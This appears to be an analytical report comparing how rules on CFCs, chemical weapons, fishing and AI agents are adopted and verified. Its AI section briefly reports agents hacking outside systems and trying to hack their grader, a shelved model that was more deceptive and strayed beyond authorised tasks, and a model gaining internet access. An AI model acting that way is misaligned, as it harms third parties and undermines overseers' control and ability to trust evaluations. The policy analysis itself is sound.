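The FAO estimated that the world had about 4.9 million fishing vessels in 2022, roughly a third of them without engines. Almost all of the 150 or so coastal states fish, though seven of them, led by China, land about half of the catch. Ownership is more concentrated in some parts of the industry. A 2015 study led by Henrik Österblom found that 13 companies controlled 11% to 16% of the world's marine catch. Enric Sala and colleagues found in 2018 that fleets from China, Taiwan, Japan, Indonesia, Spain and South Korea did about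 80% of the fishing on the high seas.

Even a few boat owners have trouble limiting their catch. Suppose that a tonne of fish left in the water grows to 1.5 tonnes by the next season, and that ten equal boats share the stock. An owner who leaves a tonne this season will catch only 0.15 tonnes more next season, while the other nine boats catch the remaining 1.35. With two boats, the owner would get back 0.75 tonnes, still less than the tonne given up. A sole owner would get all 1.5, and so would each of the ten if they all left a tonne. In this example, only a sole owner has a private reason to hold back, although a smaller group would find it easier to make and police an agreement.

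Governments can change these incentives by giving each owner a fixed share of the total permitted catch, though most of the world's fishers have no secure share. Someone with a tenth of the quota can expect a tenth of any recovery, and so has a reason to support a lower limit. But an owner who secretly catches an extra tonne keeps all of it and bears only a tenth of the damage. Shares therefore give owners more reason to support the limit and want others to obey it than to obey it themselves. Licensed companies that fish for Patagonian toothfish formed a coalition in 2003 to fight illegal fishing and offered rewards for information about pirate boats.

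### Scores

| Case | Few producers | Interest in compliance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Strong: 21 firms made most of the output | Partial: DuPont from 1986, most European firms later, small producers hardly at all | Partial |
| Chemical weapons | Partial: two large arsenals, but thousands of civilian plants | Partial: strong for the two largest owners, built through negotiation for industry, absent in some states | Partial |
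| Fish | Weak: millions of vessels, with some concentrated fleets | Weak, except where owners hold secure shares | Weak |

CFCs don't score higher because DuPont opposed restrictions for five years after international talks began in 1981. Its later support is the best-known example of this condition, but the company became interested in compliance only after regulators and a lawsuit had made unrestricted production unlikely to last.

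## The makers and deployers of AI agents and their interest in limits

The EPA could control the few companies that supplied CFCs, so it did not have to police 5,000 American businesses that used them. AI agents also depend on a small number of suppliers, but the firms and people who run them can change or remove many of the agents' limits.

### From one machine maker to millions of deployers

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC uses them to make nearly all the leading AI chips sold outside China. The research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking at about 70% in 2025. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's chips supplied over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and that Google's and Amazon's designs supplied much of the rest. Amazon, Microsoft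 and Google together received just over 60% of world spending on cloud services in 2025, according to Synergy Research.

| Layer | Main actors | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment | ASML | 1 for the most advanced lithography |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC, then Samsung and Intel | 3 |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | 5 large ones |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 3 large ones, many smaller |
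| Frontier models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI, Meta | 5 |
| Open-weight models | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others, mostly Chinese | A dozen or so strong developers |
| Agent software | Model developers, start-ups, volunteers | Thousands |
| Deployers | Firms and individuals | Many millions |

In the earlier worked example, ten inspections a year could deter cheating among up to 40 producers. There are few enough frontier developers that inspectors could visit each of them twice a year. There are far more deployers. The broadcaster CNA reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with its agent Muse in a month and a half. Ten inspections a year would deter that many deployers only if each stood to gain less than 0.00004 by cheating, compared with 10 in the worked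 example.

Agent software is easy to write once someone else has built the model. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became very popular in early 2026, began as one Austrian programmer's side project. It runs on the user's computer, can read files and send messages, and works with models from many developers. Even Anthropic's Claude Code has an option, `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, that skips every permission check.

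Developers of closed models keep some control over how their models are used. The models run on servers the developers control or license, so they can train limits into the model, refuse certain requests and cut off a customer who breaks the rules. Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters are published, can do none of this after release. The largest open-weight models need a server with several data-centre chips, but anyone can rent one by the hour.

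### The open-weight lag

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The seven-month figure is probably the better guide, because Chinese models have replaced Meta's as the strongest open-weight models. Both estimates rely on benchmarks, which may overstate the abilities of models whose developers tuned them to well-known tests.

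A limit that only closed developers enforce therefore keeps an ability away from determined deployers for perhaps half a year. After that, they can get an open-weight model with the same ability and remove the limit. The delay is useful if it gives defenders time to prepare, but it is much shorter than the time CFC rules needed to work.

The lag also limits how much American companies are willing to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. But *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states, chiefly China. If the lead is seven months, the other 5 to 17 months of that delay would have to come from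 Chinese restraint. Slower American progress might also slow Chinese developers, some of whom train on the outputs of American models, but nobody knows by how much.

### What the heads of AI companies promised in September 2026

In the essay, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and had tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

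Anthropic committed itself to only the first of the essay's three steps, none of which would halt training. That step is to give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access that employees have. The second step, common standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, depends on rivals' cooperation and, for some forms of coordination, on government support. The third depends on agreement with authoritarian governments.

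Three rivals responded within nine hours. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development, and OpenAI said it would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed the direction but said the details needed work. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), OpenAI committed to admitting outside evaluators and was willing to work with other developers with or without government support. Altman expected progress to remain rapid, but slower than it could be, because monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) have significant costs.

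These promises are about how quickly companies develop models, not what the models may do as agents. A company could slow down and still sell unbounded agents, or strictly limit its agents while developing new ones as fast as possible, so support for a slower pace is only indirect evidence of an interest in limits. But it does show that some producers now see unrestricted competition as a danger to themselves as well as to others.

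Mark Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown, arguing that people won't want agents that fail to do what they ask, so developers already have a strong incentive to align them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Meta had delayed Muse over safety and security concerns without asking anyone else to wait. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a company should pause if its product is unsafe, but otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can".

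Zuckerberg's argument works for harm to the customer, because few people will buy an assistant that empties its owner's bank account. But an agent can harm others while doing exactly what its owner wants, for example by flooding a competitor with fake enquiries. Hugging Face was not the customer of the agents that attacked it. Market pressure also requires buyers to know which agents are safe before something goes wrong.

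Anton Leicht says in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) that if one major developer defects from a slowdown, the world still faces almost as much risk. Whether this is true depends on how the risk arises. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 10% chance per year of causing a disaster without limits, and a 1% chance with them. The total chance is 41% if nobody adopts limits, 13.5% if four do and 4.9% if all five do, so four developers would achieve about three-quarters of the possible reduction. But Leicht is right if the defector takes over the others' customers and researchers, or pulls so far ahead that its models are much more dangerous than theirs.

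Leicht also notes that the companies had not agreed on what "paced" development means. They could measure it by a model's abilities, by the compute used for research, or by the split between research and serving customers. Without a definition, neither the companies nor anyone else can tell who has defected.

### The antitrust suit

On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, and asked to represent other paying subscribers across the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the essay and the public replies amounted to an agreement to improve products more slowly than the companies would under competition. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement, signed by nearly 1,400 employees of several companies, that describes intense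 pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing on restraint among themselves. They accept that any company may slow down alone, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Zuckerberg had cited liability and competition among his reasons for not joining, and Constantin's *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (2026) points out that the plaintiffs make much the same argument.

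Four executives praising an essay in public may not legally count as an agreement, because American courts usually require more than similar statements or behaviour. But if the companies did agree on a pace, safety would be a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that Congress, not the engineers, could decide whether competition was harmful.

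The alleged agreement would be a very weak form of restraint, because it set no pace and no penalty. The lawsuit matters more because it discourages companies from making promises that depend on what the others do. Companies in a collective action problem need such promises, but antitrust law makes them risky. Amodei had foreseen this and asked the government to mediate talks about them, or at least enable such talks. DuPont avoided the difficulty by asking governments to bind its competitors.

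### The White House accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that, under the accord, each company should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee that receives their reports. Companies should also limit what agents may do by making sure that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

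The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, reported in *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* that Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, along with four civil society groups and ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

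| Company | Backed a slower pace on 12 September | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| SpaceXAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | No | No | Yes |

The Paris signers promised shutdown mechanisms, which are among the most basic limits on an agent, along with outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. But *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticized the text as weak. It sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk.

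The Paris Call has a little support among companies that work with open-weight models, from Hugging Face, which hosts them, and Mistral, which publishes them. No Chinese developer signed either document. China's foreign ministry had dismissed Amodei's proposals as "fearmongering". Scott Singer, Leicht's co-author, thinks this reflects the rivalry with the United States more than a settled view, and that it may change if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

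### Costs accepted and costs avoided

Promises like these are easy to make, so a better measure of a company's interest in limits is what it gives up for them. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters reported on 28 September that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests and that, according to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. A model that strays beyond its authorised tasks is a poor basis for a bounded agent, so OpenAI gave up a planned release for the sake of limits.

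OpenAI lost fairly little, though, since it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It may lose more from its stricter rules. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes an 11-day pause in the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, after one of them gained limited access to the internet. The company now requires safety cases, as well as reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and before it is released. It says these requirements are slowing its releases.

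In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In response, the government told its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits. Even so, a rival was ready to take the business at once, which makes it unattractive for a company to hold back alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), Anthropic's chief executive says that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead, though this is a claim about his own company.

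Other evidence suggests that commercial interests still mostly favour agents with fewer limits. On the day of the White House accord, OpenAI launched a range of products meant to be more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. The New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). OpenAI had decided not to go public but was still reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

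The industry has also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes state-by-state AI rules and favours a lighter national framework, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its early backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the OpenAI president who later signed the White House accord for the company. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. The news site Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November 2026 elections and pro-safety groups did well. If so, developers may come to expect regulation, as DuPont did in 1986.

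Suppliers further up the chain have less reason to support restraint. Nvidia earns more when its customers train and run more models, and Xinhua reported in November that its quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion. *Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft Rise While Nvidia Falls* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell on the first morning of trading after Amodei's essay, while those of the other three companies rose. This pattern fits the idea that a slowdown would save the big buyers of chips money at Nvidia's expense, though share prices move for many reasons. Limits on agents might hurt Nvidia less than a slowdown, since automatic checks also need compute.

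### Whether any company is in DuPont's position

DuPont expected to profit from a rule because it could sell a more expensive product that few rivals could make. No AI company has quite that advantage. Every frontier developer can make a bounded agent by adding limits to the same kind of model that would power an unbounded one. Some limits would even shrink the leader's advantage. If every agent had to choose from the best 10% of plans instead of taking the best one, a company whose model found exceptional plans would benefit less from that ability.

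The closest parallels are in the tools that make limits cheap to follow. A rule requiring checks on every action would make Anthropic's automatic checks for Claude Code more valuable. Microsoft sells Agent 365, which lets businesses track their agents and control what each can access. A rule on permissions would bring Microsoft customers no matter whose models they used. Microsoft also has less to lose than OpenAI or Anthropic from limits on the strongest models, because its own models are not among the leaders. Its draft code for its own models fits these interests, though that does not prove they were the motive.

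These advantages are modest beside DuPont's. Companies can copy software checks much faster than they can build a chemical plant, and a developer would sell most of its agents even if there were no rule. Anthropic's stronger commercial interest may be in its reputation. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which good practices attract staff and customers, and rivals then have to adopt the same practices. That gives Anthropic more reason to adopt limits that people can see than limits that only an inspector would notice.

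### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, their proposals would look like a bid for regulatory capture, an attempt to shape the rules for their own benefit. Karpf (2026) makes a related point from the opposite political direction in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed to slow everyone down, and Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself.

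Leading AI companies have a commercial incentive to support limits. If every company halves its speed, a rival three months behind the leader needs six months to reach the leader's current position. Compliance also costs small firms proportionately more. If outside evaluation cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with sales of $20 billion and 20% at one with sales of $100 million. Amodei's essay presents coordination as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

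A law can avoid much of the harm to small firms by exempting them. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in 2026, applies only to developers that train models with very large amounts of compute, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up can hardly claim that such a law shuts it out, although a rule on open-weight models could still protect companies that sell closed models from competition.

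Failing Sacks's test is also limited evidence of insincerity, because a company that sincerely believed in the danger might still refuse to slow down alone, as any actor in a prisoner's dilemma would. It would be much better evidence if the company refused to slow down even when its rivals were bound to do the same.

DuPont's support for the ozone treaty showed that a rule backed out of self-interest can still be useful. The danger is that AI companies will write a rule that preserves their lead but does little to limit their agents. Amodei's November proposals include risk assessments, audits and speed limits set by law, which would at least leave the final decision to legislators.

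### Scores

| Group | Few producers | Interest in compliance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Strong: about five companies, all dependent on a few chip suppliers | Partial: four backed a slower pace, mostly on the condition that others join | Partial |
| Deployers | Weak: many millions, with open-weight models as an alternative | Weak, except where they bear the cost of accidents | Weak |

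Some deployers, such as banks and hospitals, already answer to regulators for what their software does, so they have good reason to want agents with narrow permissions. Most deployers have no such reason, and experienced users of Claude Code tend to approve more of its actions automatically. Frontier developers get the same overall score as the makers of CFCs but have less control over what happens to their product. A refrigerator maker could not produce its own CFCs once DuPont stopped selling them, but a deployer who dislikes a developer's limits can download another model.

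## Detecting forbidden CFCs, chemical weapons and fishing

Even a producer that supports a rule may break it if nobody would notice. The compliance rule, *G* ≤ *pL*, represents the chance of detection as a single probability, *p*, but in practice penalising a violation takes three steps: somebody must record a physical trace, somebody must attribute it to an actor, and other governments must respond. The first two steps take time, and this detection lag matters most when the violation does its harm quickly.

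Suppose observers record a trace with probability *t* and attribute it with probability *a*, and governments then impose the penalty *L* with probability *r*. The detection probability is *t* × *a*, and the violator's expected loss is *t* × *a* × *r* × *L*. The producer in the earlier example gains 10 by cheating and loses 40 if penalised, so the product of the three probabilities must be at least 0.25 to deter it. If each probability is 60%, the product is only 0.216. Even perfect detection fails to deter this producer if governments respond one time in five, because the expected loss is then 8, less than the gain of 10.

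### Illegal CFC-11

Manufacturers once used CFC-11 to make insulating foam. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006, and the Montreal Protocol's worldwide ban took full effect in 2010. But foams and old equipment still held about 1.4 million tonnes of the gas in 2008. This gas leaks out slowly and legally, and gas from an old refrigerator is identical to gas from a secret factory. Illegal production could therefore be detected only if total emissions were higher than these leaks could explain.

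Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, estimated global CFC-11 emissions from air samples taken at remote stations. The concentration of CFC-11 fell by 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017. In a simple model of the atmosphere, this slowdown implied that emissions had risen from about 54,000 to 67,000 tonnes a year, an increase of 13,000, give or take 5,000.

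The slowdown could have had innocent causes. The gas breaks down in the stratosphere, so a change in the winds that carry it there would also have slowed the decline, and there was a strong El Niño in 2015 and 2016. Montzka and colleagues tested this with more detailed simulations and found that the weather might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. But the gap in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had grown by 50%, and in the simulations it grew only when northern emissions did. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, autumn samples with high levels of CFC-11 also began to show high levels of industrial gases from eastern Asia, which had not happened before 2013.

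Old foam was also an unlikely source, because the share of its stored gas that escaped each year would have had to double in 15 years. Demolition of old buildings should have raised emissions first in rich countries, which used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, but American emissions were falling. The remaining explanation was unreported new production.

The station in Hawaii is too far from Asia for its measurements to identify the country responsible. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used measurements from two closer stations, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. The researchers used weather data to simulate how plumes of pollution had reached the stations (Dialogue Earth, *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*). They found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more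 CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from Shandong, Hebei and the surrounding provinces. This was at least 40% to 60% of the global increase.

The air samples could not identify the industry responsible, let alone the factory. But according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, the New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11, and the Chinese authorities had closed some illegal plants.

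China began a round of inspections in late 2018. Global emissions fell by about 26% between 2018 and 2019, to roughly 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the cheating began. Eastern China accounted for about 60% of the fall, though the uncertainty is large. The pandemic had not yet started, so an economic slump does not explain the fall. Chinese inspectors found much less illegal production than atmospheric measurements implied. Most of the producers therefore seem to have stopped before anyone caught them, probably because they expected inspections.

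Scientists reported the rise in emissions about five years after it began, and took another year to locate the source of much of it. The producers could sell their gas throughout, and such a delay would be disastrous for many kinds of restraint. It was tolerable here because the damage CFCs do to the ozone layer builds up over decades. From 2014 to 2018, emissions exceeded what scientists had expected by 17,000 to 37,000 tonnes a year. Five years of that equals three to six months of emissions at the peak of the late 1980s. More harm will follow, because new foam probably holds between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of the illegal gas. Even so, if the illegal production has stopped for good, it should eventually add less than 2.5% to the chlorine in the atmosphere.

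### Places the air monitors cannot see

The rest of the excess CFC-11 has no known source. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the protocol, reports that South America, Africa and Australia contributed relatively little. But a station can measure a region's emissions reliably only if the wind brings it air from there. Slides from the Secretariat recommend stations within about 1,000 to 2,000 km of likely sources. *World Ozone and Climate Treaty Needs More Eyes on the Sky* (2025), from the environmental group NRDC, cites a 2020 report on the regions that lack coverage, including eastern Europe, all of South America, and western, southern and central Asia. If the foam makers had been in central Asia, scientists would still have known that somebody was cheating, but they might never have learned where.

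Gaps in monitoring are already a problem for HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Much more of it is in the air than governments' reports imply. Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* explains that one of the main monitoring networks cannot measure emissions from India, Russia or most of China outside the east, although all of them make HCFC-22. Coverage can also lapse over time. In *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked whether China had really stopped using CFC-12, another major CFC. They noted a lack of observations after 2020, but found that emissions had continued to fall.

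Governments know about the gaps, but one that suspects its own factories of violations has little reason to want a monitoring station nearby. The Ozone Secretariat reports that governments discussed new stations at their meeting in Kigali in November 2026 but could not agree on how host countries would run them, and adopted no decision. On HFC-23, they encouraged each other to share measurements voluntarily.

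### Inspecting the chemical industry

Verification under the Chemical Weapons Convention begins with declarations because nobody can find hidden nerve agents by sampling the world's air. A new member has 30 days to declare its weapons and the plants that made them. Every year it must also declare civilian plants that handle more than set amounts of the chemicals on three lists, called schedules.

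| Schedule | Chemicals | Examples | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons and close ingredients with almost no peaceful use | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | At most one tonne per state, for research, medicine or protection |
| 2 | Ingredients and agents with small-scale commercial uses | Thiodiglycol | Declarations, and inspections of larger users |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry uses in bulk | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Declarations above 30 tonnes a year, inspections above 200 |

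Chlorine is on none of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, which inspectors use to decide where to look, because too many water works and factories need it. It is still illegal as a weapon, since the convention bans any toxic chemical that a state intends to use for a forbidden purpose. Whether a cylinder of chlorine is legal therefore depends on what its owner plans to do with it.

In a routine inspection, an OPCW team compares the plant and its records with the declaration. It can also take samples and analyze them with a portable instrument that separates the chemicals and identifies each one by the masses of its fragments. The software can check the results against a library of relevant chemicals and hide everything else, so the owner can allow the test with less risk of exposing secrets. Before the pandemic, the OPCW made about 240 industry inspections a year. With about 5,000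 plants open to inspection, the average plant could expect one about every 20 years, though plants with the most dangerous chemicals get more. At those odds, a penalty would have to be about 200 to outweigh a gain of 10.

Routine inspectors also visit only the plants that a state has declared. For other sites, the negotiators created the challenge inspection, which any member can demand anywhere in another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can block the request only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. But the accused can keep the team outside the site for up to 108 hours after it arrives in the country. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that did might have to reveal how it knew where to look, and if the inspectors found nothing, the accused would claim to be innocent.

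The use of chemical weapons is much easier to detect than their possession. Sarin breaks down within days, but into compounds that have few other sources and can persist for years. In 1992 investigators took soil from bomb craters in Birjinni, a Kurdish village that Iraqi aircraft had attacked in 1988, and British government chemists found breakdown products of sarin in it.

### Proof and punishment in Syria

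Chemical attacks in Syria left investigators plenty of physical evidence. When rockets carrying sarin hit the Damascus suburb of Ghouta in August 2013, UN inspectors were already in the city. They reached the area within five days and confirmed the use of sarin within a month, but their mandate did not allow them to name the attacker. OPCW fact-finders, who began work in 2014 and soon confirmed chlorine attacks, had the same restriction.

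In 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint team with the OPCW to identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. It found the Syrian government responsible for three chlorine attacks and for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Part of the evidence was that impurities in the sarin matched those in an ingredient Syria had handed over for destruction, so the attacker had probably used material from the government's own programme. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate.

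OPCW members voted in 2018 to let the organisation itself identify attackers in Syria. This restored attribution, but the new team took until January 2023 to name the Syrian air force as responsible for the April 2018 attack on Douma.

The response was weaker still. Russia and China had vetoed Security Council sanctions in February 2017. As Wasil and colleagues note, OPCW members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, including its vote. The heavier penalties came from a few governments acting outside the organisation. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base three days after Khan Shaykhun, and joined Britain and France in striking three sites a week after Douma. These governments relied on their own intelligence rather than waiting for the investigators. Chlorine attacks continued after the 2017 strike. They became rare after the 2018 strikes, but by then the government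 had retaken much of the territory it had been trying to clear, so it is hard to say how much the strikes achieved.

Syria's large chemical attacks were almost certain to be detected, and attribution became more likely with time, but punishment was unlikely and unpredictable. Better laboratories would have made little difference to the government's calculation, because Russia could block most penalties whatever the samples contained.

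Undeclared weapons were harder to find. Syria declared 23 sites in 2013. Sampling later found traces of undeclared agents, and Syria amended its declaration many times, but inspectors could not search the whole country. The OPCW gained wide access only after the Assad government fell in December 2024. Searches have since found undeclared munitions, more than 12 years after the original declaration.

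### Watching fishing boats from space

Satellites can find a fishing boat more easily than a small amount of sarin because the boat is large, slow and mostly metal. Many boats also carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS) transponder, which broadcasts the ship's identity, position, course and speed by radio every few seconds. AIS is mainly meant to prevent collisions, but satellites also pick up the signal. Trawlers move at characteristic speeds and make characteristic turns when fishing, so software can usually detect fishing from their tracks. Governments also require many boats to carry a separate vessel monitoring system, which sends their positions to the authorities, who usually keep them confidential.

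A crew can switch off an AIS transponder or give it a false identity. In a 2022 study, Heather Welch and colleagues identified more than 55,000 suspected cases of fishing vessels deliberately switching off their transponders between 2017 and 2019. These gaps hid up to 6% of the studied vessels' activity. Many other boats never carry AIS, and most countries do not require it on small ones.

Radar satellites can find boats that don't broadcast their positions, even at night or through cloud. They send down microwave pulses, which metal hulls reflect strongly. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, published by Fernando Paolo and colleagues in Nature in January 2024, analysed radar images of coastal waters from 2017 to 2021. The researchers used a neural network to detect vessels and estimate which were fishing, and compared each detection with AIS positions at the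 same moment. They estimated that 72% to 76% of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data, compared with 21% to 30% of transport and energy vessels.

In public tracking data, Europe and Asia appeared to have similar amounts of fishing in their waters. With untracked boats included, Asia had about 70% of the fishing vessels and Europe about 10%.

An untracked boat is not necessarily illegal, since many of these boats had no duty to carry AIS and others may have been reporting to their own governments in confidence. The study covered only about 15% of the ocean, although most industrial activity takes place there. The radar misses most boats shorter than about 15 metres and usually passes over a place only once every several days. It also can't identify a boat by name, so somebody has to follow the boat to port or photograph it.

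Investigators can learn more by combining sources. Jaeyoon Park and colleagues used AIS ship-tracking signals, radar, high-resolution photographs and a sensor that detects the bright lamps of squid boats to study North Korean waters, where UN sanctions had banned foreign fishing. In 2020 they reported that more than 900 vessels of Chinese origin had fished there in 2017 and more than 700 in 2018. They identified the fleet's origin, but not most of the individual owners.

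Satellites are most useful when the rule concerns a place. If nobody may fish in an area, any boat fishing there is breaking the rule. In 2025 Jennifer Raynor and colleagues found about nine times fewer industrial fishing vessels per square kilometre in strictly protected areas than in unprotected coastal waters. This may be partly because governments tend to protect places where few people fish. Still, it suggests that industrial vessels mostly stay out of areas where anybody could see them breaking the law.

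Catch limits are much harder to police from space, because a boat within its quota looks the same as one that has exceeded it. (Similarly, inspectors can check an oil tanker's equipment more easily than what it discharges at sea.) Satellites also can't see the fish that crews throw overboard to make room for more valuable ones. After New Zealand's government put cameras on many of its inshore boats, crews reported almost 50% more discarded fish. Most of the increase was presumably fish that crews had already been discarding without reporting.

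### Vaynman and Volpe's study of weapons

A violation is easier to detect if it looks different from something legal. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) tested how much this matters for arms control. They listed 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, from early firearms to cyber weapons. Some of these changed character over time, so the list covers 29 episodes.

They classified each episode by the technology's distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability depends on whether the military version looks different, whether states develop and deploy it differently, and how quickly they could convert a civilian version. Low distinguishability increases the need for inspections. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors checking a niche technology learn little about anything else, but high integration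 makes inspections more dangerous to accept because checking one weapon may expose many other secrets.

| Type of technology | Episodes | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable, niche | 2 | Few obstacles | Agreements on long-range missiles from the 1970s and on early space weapons |
| Indistinguishable, niche | 6 | Intrusive inspections or narrow bans | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons; none on early firearms, early rockets or hypersonic vehicles |
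| Distinguishable, widely used | 16 | Little or no on-site inspection | Many agreements, such as those on warships and aircraft |
| Indistinguishable, widely used | 5 | No workable agreement | None on cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles or later space weapons; a biological weapons treaty without verification |

The best evidence comes from technologies that moved between groups. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell what Soviet satellites were for, and in 1967 the superpowers agreed, without any inspections, to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. In the 1970s satellites became useful for many military and commercial purposes, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons then failed. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans found no way to prove it was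 harmless. A 1984 Reagan administration report concluded that a full ban could not be verified and that inspections would reveal too much. Poor relations don't fully explain the failure, because the two governments agreed to intrusive missile inspections in the same decade.

Missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart during the 1960s. Coe and Vaynman's earlier work stressed that better satellites made it possible to limit missiles in 1972. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the rockets had also changed. By 1962 American analysts had already found the main Soviet space facilities, but the Soviets used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles. Even in 1964, a sharper photograph would not have shown what a rocket on a shared launch pad was for. By 1971 the missiles were in underground silos, and the larger space rockets were launching from separate sites. The two explanations are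 hard to separate, though, because analysts needed satellites to see the silos.

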